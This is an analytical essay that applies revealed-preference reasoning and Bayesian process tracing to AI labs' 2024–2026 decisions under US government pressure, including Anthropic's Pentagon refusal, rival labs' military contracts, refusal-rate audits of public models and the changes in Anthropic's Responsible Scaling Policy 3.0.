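The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed revealed preference in 1938, because economists could see what shoppers bought but not how much satisfaction they got from it. If a shopper buys basket *x* when she could have afforded basket *y*, she reveals that she prefers *x*. In symbols, she buys *x* at prices *p*, and *p*·*x* ≥ *p*·*y*, where *p*·*x* is the total cost of *x*. Samuelson also required consistency. If she later buys *y*, it should be because she can no longer afford *x*. Otherwise, her tastes must have changed.

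A choice of this kind puts a bound on how much the chooser values something but doesn't show the exact amount. Someone who turns down £50 for an old watch values it at more than £50, perhaps far more.

The same reasoning applies to a lab only under several conditions. The researcher has to know which options the lab had, and the lab must have been free to take any of them. The researcher also needs a rough idea of what the lab expected to happen, because a lab that thinks a threat is a bluff believes it is giving up very little by defying it. The same people should also be making the decision each time, because a new chief executive can reverse a policy without anyone having changed their mind.

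### Putting a price on a refusal

Suppose a government offers a lab a contract on condition that it drops a restriction. The lab should refuse if the restriction is worth more to it than everything it loses by refusing:

*V* > *P* + *qL* − *G*

*V* is the restriction's value to the lab in money, including the value the lab places on its principles, on avoiding lawsuits and on keeping staff who would resign if it gave in. *P* is the profit the lab expects from the contract. *L* is what it would lose if the government punished it for refusing, *q* is the probability of that punishment, and *G* is the new business it expects to win by refusing. The right-hand side is the price of refusing.

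In this invented example, a lab refuses in February and accepts in October. The table shows two versions of the October case, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| | Contract profit | Expected penalty | Gain from refusing | Price of refusing | Choice | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 50 | 40% × 500 = 200 | 30 | 220 | Refuses | *V* is above 220 |
| October, if the threat has grown | 50 | 80% × 500 = 400 | 0 | 450 | Accepts | *V* is below 450 |
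| October, if the threat has faded | 50 | 10% × 500 = 50 | 0 | 100 | Accepts | *V* is below 100 |

If the threat has grown, the lab may value the restriction as much as it did in February, since a constant value of $300 million would explain both choices. If the threat has faded, no constant value explains both, so the lab must value the restriction less now.

An outsider who misjudges the lab's expectations can easily get this wrong. If the lab put the chance of punishment in February at only 10%, the price of refusing was $70 million, and accepting at $100 million in October is consistent with that refusal. A refusal under threat is also more informative than an ordinary one. Without the threat, the February refusal would have revealed only that the lab valued the restriction at more than $20 million.

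Most of what Anthropic stood to lose came from the threatened penalties. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had capped its award at $200 million, and thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, wrote that the company was willing to see the contract terminated. Anthropic later told a court that the penalties could cost it several billion dollars in revenue. Even a one-in-ten chance of losing $3 billion is an expected loss of $300 million, which is more than the entire award. But Anthropic gave its estimate during a lawsuit, when it had a reason to make the damage look large, and Amodei may have expected judges to block the worst of the penalties.

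Hegseth's threat to compel supply changes the calculation, because refusing might not have saved the restriction. If a lab thinks there is a 30% chance that the government will take the unrestricted model anyway, it is paying $220 million for a 70% chance of keeping the restriction, which raises the bound to $314 million ($220 million / 0.7).

The consequences of refusing the clause have also changed since February. On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit's ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). If Anthropic accepted the clause now, a researcher could not tell from the acceptance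 alone whether the company cared less about surveillance or had learned that the penalty would last.

### What the other labs accepted

Anthropic's rivals faced a similar demand and signed. On 1 May 2026 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks, and mentioned no exceptions. The table shows what outsiders know about the main labs' terms.

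| Lab | Decision | Terms | Who controls the safety settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused, 26 February | Wanted to keep two explicit bans | No agreement |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Accepted, by 23 February | Reportedly no restrictions | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | Accepted 27 February; amended 2 March | "All lawful purposes", with limits that refer to law and department policy | OpenAI, by its own account |
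| Google | Accepted, late April | All lawful use, with a statement of what the system "should not be used for" | Google, but it must adjust them when the government asks |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's. The contracts share the lawful-use standard, but Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) called Google's more permissive than OpenAI's because the two differ on safety settings.

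The eight acceptances should not simply be counted against the one refusal, because a company with no restriction to give up reveals nothing about restrictions by signing. Nvidia and Oracle mainly sell chips and computing services. Reflection had not publicly released a model, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth.

The dates also show that xAI's deal can't have been a response to Anthropic's designation. Press reports of the deal appeared on 23 February, the day before Hegseth's ultimatum. Hegseth's January memorandum may have influenced xAI, and so may the prospect of taking a rival's business. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* argued that week that labs which took Anthropic's place would show that their safety commitments were marketing, and that xAI had already done so.

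Google is a better candidate for deterrence. It signed about two months after the designation and about three weeks after the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it. But Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote on X, "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this", which suggests the company had been considering a deal since about the time of the ultimatum. Turner also complained that Google could not veto any use.

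In February, Google had left another military project, a $100 million Pentagon programme for voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. The programme was a prize contest, so Google gave up only a chance of winning. If that chance was one in five, its expected loss was at most $20 million. Both of Google's decisions could come from one stable preference against building weapons directly, if it was willing to give up $20 million for that preference but not willing to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

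### Did Anthropic refuse the deal that OpenAI took?

Comparing the two companies makes sense only if they had the same options. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had obtained limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic. If so, Anthropic turned down a worse contract, and its refusal doesn't show that it valued the two bans more than OpenAI did. It would show that if Anthropic could have had OpenAI's terms and found them too weak.

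OpenAI's public account leaves both possibilities open. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every lab, and that it didn't know why Anthropic could not reach the deal. Warren asked Hegseth whether any of the eight companies had received terms or narrower language that he had not offered Anthropic. His answer would help more in comparing the two companies than commentary on their values would.

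Warren also cited a press report that defence officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Each new supplier makes Claude easier to replace, which weakens Anthropic's bargaining position whatever the supplier intended.

### What OpenAI's wording permits

OpenAI set out three "red lines" that prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The third went beyond Anthropic's two bans. The parts of the contract that OpenAI published allow the department to use the system for all lawful purposes, then list limits that mostly refer to existing laws and policies.

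After the announcement, critics said the contract left room for mass surveillance, and many customers switched to Claude. Altman admitted the deal had been "rushed", and on 2 March OpenAI published new language that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The new language also covers personal data that the government buys, the gap Amodei had complained about. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the language but not yet signed it.

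OpenAI says the contract makes domestic mass surveillance impossible, and that the department told it such surveillance was illegal anyway. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, found two weaknesses in the new text. The word "intentionally" may exclude from the limit any information about Americans that the system finds while doing something else. The limit also opens with "consistent with applicable laws", so the government, which interprets those laws in practice, may decide what the limit forbids. Warren raised the first problem when she asked whether the eight contracts allow incidental surveillance.

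The limit on weapons applies "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren pointed out that no law bars the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and asked whether it planned to change its own directive on them. OpenAI had already said that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. The published passage does date the weapons directive to January 2023, but Tillipman noted that nobody can judge how this freeze on the rules works without the full contract.

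OpenAI's other argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, while OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud. That seems right for a drone that has lost contact with its base. But a weapon with a working data link could in principle take instructions from a model on a distant server. OpenAI would then have to rely on the contract and on its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring it runs around the model.

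The safety stack may be OpenAI's strongest protection, because it can block a use before it happens, while terminating a contract comes afterwards. But Tillipman asked what happens when the stack blocks a lawful request. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests that officials would expect such a request to be let through. Altman told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and said he hoped the government would tolerate the safety stack because the models were good.

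OpenAI's amendment took only a few days, so the department was evidently willing to accept more explicit wording about surveillance than the first contract contained. The first contract therefore doesn't show the most protection OpenAI could have obtained. Nor does the amendment show that OpenAI valued protection more by Monday than it had on Friday, since public criticism had made the original wording harder to keep.

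### How a contract can set aside an unchanged policy

A lab can give up a restriction without changing the text of its public policy. Suppose the policy bans using the model to track people without their consent. The lab then signs a contract that permits one agency all lawful uses and takes precedence over the standard terms. The ban no longer applies to that agency, but a coder who compares the old and new public policies will correctly mark it "retained".

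Google's Pentagon deal lets the company truthfully repeat its public commitment while having no power to enforce it. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which relied on reporting by The Information, reports that the contract repeats that view but gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The contract also requires Google to help adjust its filters when the government asks.

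When the military uses a lab's model through another company's system, as it has used Claude through one run by the software company Palantir, a separate commercial agreement between the lab and that company may set the terms. A coder should therefore keep separate records for the public policy, the government contract, any agreement with an intermediary, and the lab's technical controls, and should count a weakening in any one of them as a weakening of the commitment.

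Most of those records are hard to obtain. The Intercept (2026) noted in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of its contract. It later sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes many of those pages as heavily redacted. Only one contract in the set, OpenAI's, covered classified networks.

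One OpenAI document in the release contained a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February seemed to show that OpenAI had agreed to this version of the contract. OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the phrase was not in the final agreement. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

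On present evidence, a researcher should code the phrase as a Pentagon demand and OpenAI's response as disputed. If OpenAI did accept the phrase on 6 February, it did so three weeks before Anthropic was punished, so fear of the same punishment would not explain the decision.

### Watching what models refuse

A lab also chooses which requests to train a model to refuse, and outsiders can observe these choices by sending the model requests. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, a system that sends the same requests to several models every two weeks and records how often each one refuses.

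The study started with 421 topics, 401 from the polling organisation Pew Research Center and 20 from research on censorship in China. It matched these to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and froze the text of each page so that later edits could not affect the results. The system sends a model the words "repeat after me" followed by a page, then searches the answer for phrases such as "I can't repeat". Wikipedia's tone is neutral, so a refusal is probably a response to the subject rather than to offensive language.

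In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and its newer GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused about 31% of the pages on topics sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. Chinese rules require AI companies' output to reflect "core socialist values", so DeepSeek's higher refusal rate is expected and suggests that the method can detect a government's influence on a model.

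The system also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% of pages, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%. Texas legislators passed a bill that week allowing lawsuits against people who distribute abortion medication. Dai and colleagues could only speculate about whether the two were connected.

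These jumps involve very few pages. The rise to 20% on abortion came from two pages, each requested only once per round. Models also answer the same request differently at different times. GPT-4.1 was inconsistent on 5.6% of all pages over the study, and about 70% of its refusals cited the length of the text, although it repeated hundreds of longer pages. With 52 categories on five systems, some will jump by chance.

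Dai and colleagues therefore ran several prompts another 100 times each on GPT-4.1. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating the text the other 12. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page before. These results make it likely that the model's handling of abortion really changed, but they don't show why.

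### An audit around a political threat

The same design could test how models respond to military, surveillance and political requests before and after a threat. It would need different prompts, because a model that repeats an encyclopedia article about surveillance may still refuse to conduct surveillance. The researcher could write requests at several levels of seriousness, from explaining how location data works to picking out one invented person's movements from a made-up list. Requests about unrelated subjects, such as fraud, would be the comparison. The researcher should run each prompt many times in every round.

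Suppose there are 50 surveillance prompts and 50 fraud prompts. After a threat, the average refusal rate falls from 60% to 40% on surveillance and from 30% to 28% on fraud. The difference-in-differences is −20 − (−2) = −18 percentage points. If the changes for individual prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30/√50, or 4.2 points, for each group and 6.0 points for the difference between them. The estimated effect is three times its standard error. Running each prompt a thousand times would not reduce the standard error much further, because the changes vary so much from prompt to prompt.

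The comparison group matters because new models often refuse fewer requests of every kind, as GPT-5 did. A researcher would also want to keep testing the old model for as long as the lab offers it. Yielding to political pressure could make a model refuse more or less, depending on the topic. A lab might make its model more willing to help with surveillance to please the Pentagon, or less willing to criticise the president to please him.

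None of this reaches the models that governments buy. The new agreements cover two tiers of classified networks, the lower of which holds information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Outside researchers cannot send prompts to models on those networks. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, is also open only to department personnel. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August. An official with access told Vincent that the platform does not accept automated requests, so even a willing insider would have to type each prompt by hand.

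The versions the Pentagon uses may also differ from the public ones. OpenAI says it does not give the department models with the "guardrails off", but the request for minimal refusals shows that the Pentagon wanted a special version, and Google's filters can be changed on request. An audit of public models would detect pressure only if a lab loosened the model everyone uses, and it would not show whether the military version had changed.

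### The call for slower development

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of the leading labs publicly took a position that the president opposed. Berkowitz (2026) gives the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 10 a.m. Amodei published an essay arguing that labs needed to pace the development of their most capable models. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m.

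Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). CBS News quoted him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (*Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributed his position mainly to competition with China.

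This would not have happened if the punishment of Anthropic had made every lab afraid to displease the administration on any subject. Three of the four companies had new Pentagon contracts to lose, and the fourth was still in court over its own. Such a general fear is therefore very unlikely. A narrower fear of refusing military use is still possible, since the four men were discussing the speed of development, not refusing to let the military use a model.

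The statements also required little sacrifice at the time, since they bound nobody to a date, a limit or a method. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies already in the lead. Amodei had said that American labs could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed. By Samuelson's standard, a lab reveals a preference for slower development when it delays a model it could have sold.

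Political pressure may even have encouraged the call. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that the companies might be trying to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Executives who feared Congress more than the White House would have had good reason to make the call.

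### When public positions hide private ones

Inferring preferences from public behaviour requires care because people may misrepresent what they want under social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). For example, someone who dislikes a government may join its parade because staying at home would attract attention. Their attendance shows that they would rather march than risk trouble, but not that they support the government.

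Kuran used this idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. Each person had a threshold, the number of others who had to protest before it felt safe to join in. As long as nobody protested, the government looked popular. Once a few people did, others followed, and their protests drew in more.

The same arithmetic could fit 12 September. Suppose the four companies had thresholds of zero, one, two and three, where a threshold is the number of other companies that must speak before a company will. All four would speak within a day. If the first threshold were one instead of zero, all four would stay silent, even though their private opinions had not changed. Nobody knows the real thresholds. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, but Berkowitz noted that he had not joined previous industry-wide calls for a slowdown.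 He may have been waiting for rival labs to go first, or he may have changed his mind. The example shows why a researcher should not treat a long silence at several labs as several independent decisions.

Labs can also falsify their preferences in opposite directions for different audiences. On 27 February Altman publicly backed Anthropic's stand, and within hours he announced OpenAI's deal. The public record doesn't show whether he sincerely held both positions, overstated his support for Anthropic to please his staff, or accepted looser terms than he wanted in order to please the Pentagon. OpenAI says that it opposed the designation and wanted to calm the dispute, which would fit the first explanation.

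### When defiance pays

Anthropic's refusal may have helped its business. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts in the days after the refusal. A sceptic could argue that the company cared little about the two bans and refused for the publicity.

In the formula, this gain is *G*, and a large enough *G* brings the bound down to zero. But *G* should be the gain Anthropic expected when it refused, not the gain it actually got. Few companies would expect a public quarrel with the president to bring them customers, and this one also alarmed many of Anthropic's existing customers. Internal sales forecasts from late February would help settle what Anthropic expected, but download numbers from March can't, because they only show what happened after it refused.

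Private negotiations are another way around the problem, because customers can't reward a refusal they never hear about. If early drafts confirm that OpenAI deleted "minimal refusal rates" in February, when it had no reason to expect the document to become public, that would be good evidence that it cared about keeping control of its models. By the same reasoning, Anthropic apparently valued most of its other military restrictions less than the Pentagon's business, since it agreed to drop them in private talks in 2025, before anyone had threatened a designation.

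## Did pressure cause a particular change? The case of Anthropic's February 2026 policy

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum. The new version no longer implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. The timing makes it reasonable to ask whether the two were connected.

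To tell whether pressure caused a particular change, a researcher needs evidence about who proposed the change, when, and why. Political scientists weigh such evidence with a method called process tracing. Event studies and indices can't answer this question, because they estimate average effects across many labs or months.

### How process tracing works

In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) defines the method as the systematic examination of "diagnostic evidence", which helps tell one explanation from another. He describes four kinds of test, building on work by political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett.

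Checking whether a murder suspect was in town on the night of the crime is a hoop test. A suspect who was elsewhere is cleared, but being in town proves little, since thousands of other people were there too. In a smoking-gun test, finding the suspect with the gun nearly proves guilt, but not finding it proves little, because murderers usually get rid of the weapon. A straw-in-the-wind test makes guilt slightly more or less likely, and a doubly decisive test either proves guilt or rules it out.

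The tests differ in how likely the evidence is under each explanation. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if pressure caused the change / chance of the evidence if a rival cause did

A ratio above 1 favours pressure. Bayes' rule then updates the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The chances in this table are illustrative.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if pressure was the cause | Chance if a rival was | Ratio if the evidence turns up | Ratio if it does not |
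|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 98% | 1% | 98 | 0.02 |

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, consider the four labels unnecessary, because evidence always supports a hypothesis by degrees. They also insist on comparing a hypothesis with specific rivals. A suspect's glove at the crime scene is strong evidence of guilt if the only other possible culprit is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the alternative is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted the glove. Likewise, nobody can estimate how likely a piece of evidence would be if something other than pressure caused the change without specifying that other cause.

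Causes can also work together, so Fairfield and Charman treat each combination as a separate hypothesis, such as "mostly competition, with some political influence".

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called itself a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and had applied ASL-3 to relevant models since May 2025. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause if a future model needed stronger safeguards than the company had ready.

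That promise had an exception. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the second version widened the exception. The footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

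| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks above acceptable levels | Implied pause, with an escape clause | Delay only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Theft of a model by a hostile state | Stronger security required at higher capability levels | Stronger security recommended to the industry; Anthropic commits to keep ASL-3 |
| AI that automates AI research | "Affirmative case" for safety once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | One higher threshold, with a "strong argument" for safety recommended to the industry |
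| Reports on risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |
| Plans for new safeguards | No public roadmap | Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals |

The competitor clauses require more than the word "dropped" suggests. Anthropic promises that if it develops a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. But Anthropic decides whether either situation exists, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

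Anthropic weakened its promises about future models but did not lower its existing safeguards. Zhu counted 86 material changes, 27 of which Anthropic did not identify in its own account of the revision.

Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research institute GovAI, changed their minds about the new policy while studying it. At first they viewed it rather negatively, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to think it was better for Anthropic to weaken a promise openly than to leave in place one it would not have kept. They also valued the Risk Reports, though Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, and worried that other labs would copy the weaker promises without the reports. They think whether the update does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how its rivals react.

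Other critics were much more upset by the change. Some people in the AI safety community said Anthropic employees had repeatedly assured them that the policy would bind the company when keeping it hurt the company, and that others had chosen careers on that understanding. They also argued that a company has not committed to a pause if it can delete the promise once pausing looks like a bad idea.

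According to the abstract of an article by James Mahoney on BetterEvaluation, process tracing has to establish that an outcome occurred before it can explain why. Here the outcome is disputed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that the pause had only ever been "implied", but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was firm. The escape clause supports his reading. But Anthropic described a commitment in version 2.2 that it no longer makes in version 3.0, so it weakened the text regardless of what its executives had privately expected to do.

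### Was the Pentagon responsible?

The argument that pressure caused the change has four premises:

1. The threat came before Anthropic decided on the change.
2. What Anthropic dropped matches what the government demanded.
3. Other causes do not suffice to explain the change.
4. Without the threat, Anthropic would have kept the commitment.

The ultimatum itself came too late to have caused the change, because Anthropic could not have prepared and approved version 3.0 in the hours after Hegseth's meeting. The new version is a 19-page rewrite, and Anthropic published its first Roadmap and Risk Report alongside it. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

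Karnofsky wrote that he began pushing for the change in February 2025. The dispute over usage restrictions did not begin until that autumn, so it cannot have started the revision if his date is right.

The wider dispute with the Pentagon could still have influenced the board's final decision. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that the "all lawful uses" clause was already a sticking point before the ultimatum. The dispute may therefore have begun before the board approved the text, but Anthropic has not published the approval date. The closeness of the dates is weak evidence that pressure caused the change, since about half the days between January 2025 and August 2026 fell within a month of some Anthropic revision.

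The second premise is weaker. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift limits on how the military could use Claude. Even the compromise it offered that week was about surveillance and autonomy, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. The RSP deals with catastrophic risks and refers readers to the Usage Policy for other concerns, so dropping its pause commitment gave the Pentagon no new permission to use Claude for surveillance or weapons. Two days later, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to lift limits on military use.

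There is no public evidence that any official asked Anthropic to change its framework. It is still possible that the military did not want a supplier that might stop releasing models, or that Anthropic softened the framework as a sign of goodwill while it held out on the two bans. Anthropic did not explain why it removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The removal might look like a concession on a military subject, but removing a risk from the framework does not allow a customer to use Claude for it.

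Anthropic had other reasons that could explain the change without pressure from the Pentagon. The main one given in the policy is competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

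When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests could not clearly show when a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and even a large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Anthropic feared that such evidence would not persuade other companies or governments to act.

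Security was another problem. Anthropic quoted a report in which the research organisation RAND called its strictest proposed security standard "currently not possible". Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, perhaps for years.

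Karnofsky also said that staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could have forced a pause. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the incentive.

These explanations come from a company and an employee defending their own decision. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial reason not to pause, which it did not list. But that reason is also unrelated to the Pentagon, so it further weakens the third premise. Anthropic said that the new policy was unrelated to the Pentagon talks. It would probably have said this whether or not it was true, so the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

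Anthropic would almost certainly have published the same text without the ultimatum. It probably would have done so even if there had been no dispute at all, because Karnofsky's reasons would still have applied.

It is harder to say what Anthropic would have done in a different political climate. The company named "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one of three things that made the old policy unworkable, along with ambiguous tests and requirements it could not meet alone. A law requiring every lab to meet the same standards would have removed much of Anthropic's worry about falling behind. Karnofsky wrote that the situation might be different with strong political will to slow AI down. But he also wrote that his disappointment about regulation was not recent, and that he saw the revision mainly as a way to fix design flaws.

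The climate was a political influence, but it was political pressure only if officials had let Anthropic know that keeping the commitment, or lobbying for strict laws, would hurt the company.

Anthropic's later behaviour is weak evidence that it did not drop the pause commitment to please the Pentagon. If that had been the motive, Anthropic would have had less reason to keep the change by July, when it knew the concession had failed. Yet its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, kept the separate industry recommendations and the commitments tied to competitors. The evidence is weak because Anthropic would have found it embarrassing to restore a structure it had just called unworkable.

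### The same evidence in numbers

A Bayesian calculation can compare three explanations:

- **Dispute:** Fear of the Pentagon led Anthropic to drop the commitment.
- **Climate:** Anthropic had its own reasons, but would have kept the commitment if strong federal regulation had looked likely.
- **Own reasons:** Anthropic would have dropped the commitment in any political climate.

Every probability in the table is illustrative. Each one is a guess at how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true.

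| Evidence | Dispute | Climate | Own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic released version 3.0 at the height of the dispute | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Karnofsky dates his push to February 2025 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The revision left usage limits alone, and Anthropic refused the clause | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic listed the political climate among its reasons | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Karnofsky put design flaws first | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
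| **All five multiplied** | **0.0009** | **0.0259** | **0.0173** |
| **Probability, if all three start out equal** | **2%** | **59%** | **39%** |

Each figure in the last row is one product divided by the sum of all three. On these numbers, the dispute is very unlikely to have caused the change. A reader who began 80% sure that it did, and split the other 20% evenly between the other two explanations, would end up 14% sure.

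The choice between the other two explanations is much less certain. I put the chance that Karnofsky would put design flaws first if the "climate" explanation were true at 0.3. If it were 0.2, the two explanations would be equally likely. My estimate is too rough to distinguish 0.2 from 0.3, so we can't tell from the evidence whether the political climate made the difference.

The result also depends on Karnofsky's two statements. Without them, the probability that the dispute caused the change would rise from 2% to 14% for a reader who started with equal odds, and to 56% for the reader who started at 80%. Multiplying the rows also treats them as independent evidence, but Fairfield and Charman point out that each probability should take account of the evidence already counted. Someone who would shade the truth about when he started might also shade it about why, so Karnofsky's second statement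 should get less weight than his first.

Fairfield and Charman warn that such numbers are partly arbitrary. Their main use is to show where people disagree. *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett's (2022) review of the pair's later book, reports a similar defence, that the method exposes judgements researchers had to make anyway. Two people who disagree about version 3.0 could compare tables and find that they agree about the Pentagon's demand but not about whether to believe Karnofsky.

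### OpenAI's ban on military use, January 2024

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy barred users from harming themselves or others and still gave weapons as an example, but it omitted "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion. According to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, it went mostly unnoticed until that Friday, when The Intercept reported it in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

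No public threat preceded this change. Joe Biden was president, and defence officials were interested in language models but had made no publicly known demands. Two months earlier, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks had called AI a key part of the department's plans, but cautioned that most of the available systems were not mature enough to meet its ethical principles. The first premise is therefore false, unless an agency threatened OpenAI in private.

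But the second premise, which fails for Anthropic's new framework, is much better supported in OpenAI's case. OpenAI removed the specific wording that restricted its work with military customers. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools. According to Army Technology, a spokesperson said it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed such work.

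OpenAI also said it wanted a clearer and more readable policy. That could explain why it rewrote the policy, but hardly why it deleted a phrase that was already clear, and when The Intercept asked whether the new rule against harm covered all military use, OpenAI's spokesperson declined to say. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer whom The Intercept consulted, thought the new wording put flexibility and compliance with the law ahead of safety.

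Commercial interest is a stronger rival explanation. Palazzolo noted that the narrower rule could open up the lucrative defence market, and by October Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was quietly pitching its products to the US military. If OpenAI wanted those customers, it would have had enough reason to delete the ban even without political pressure.

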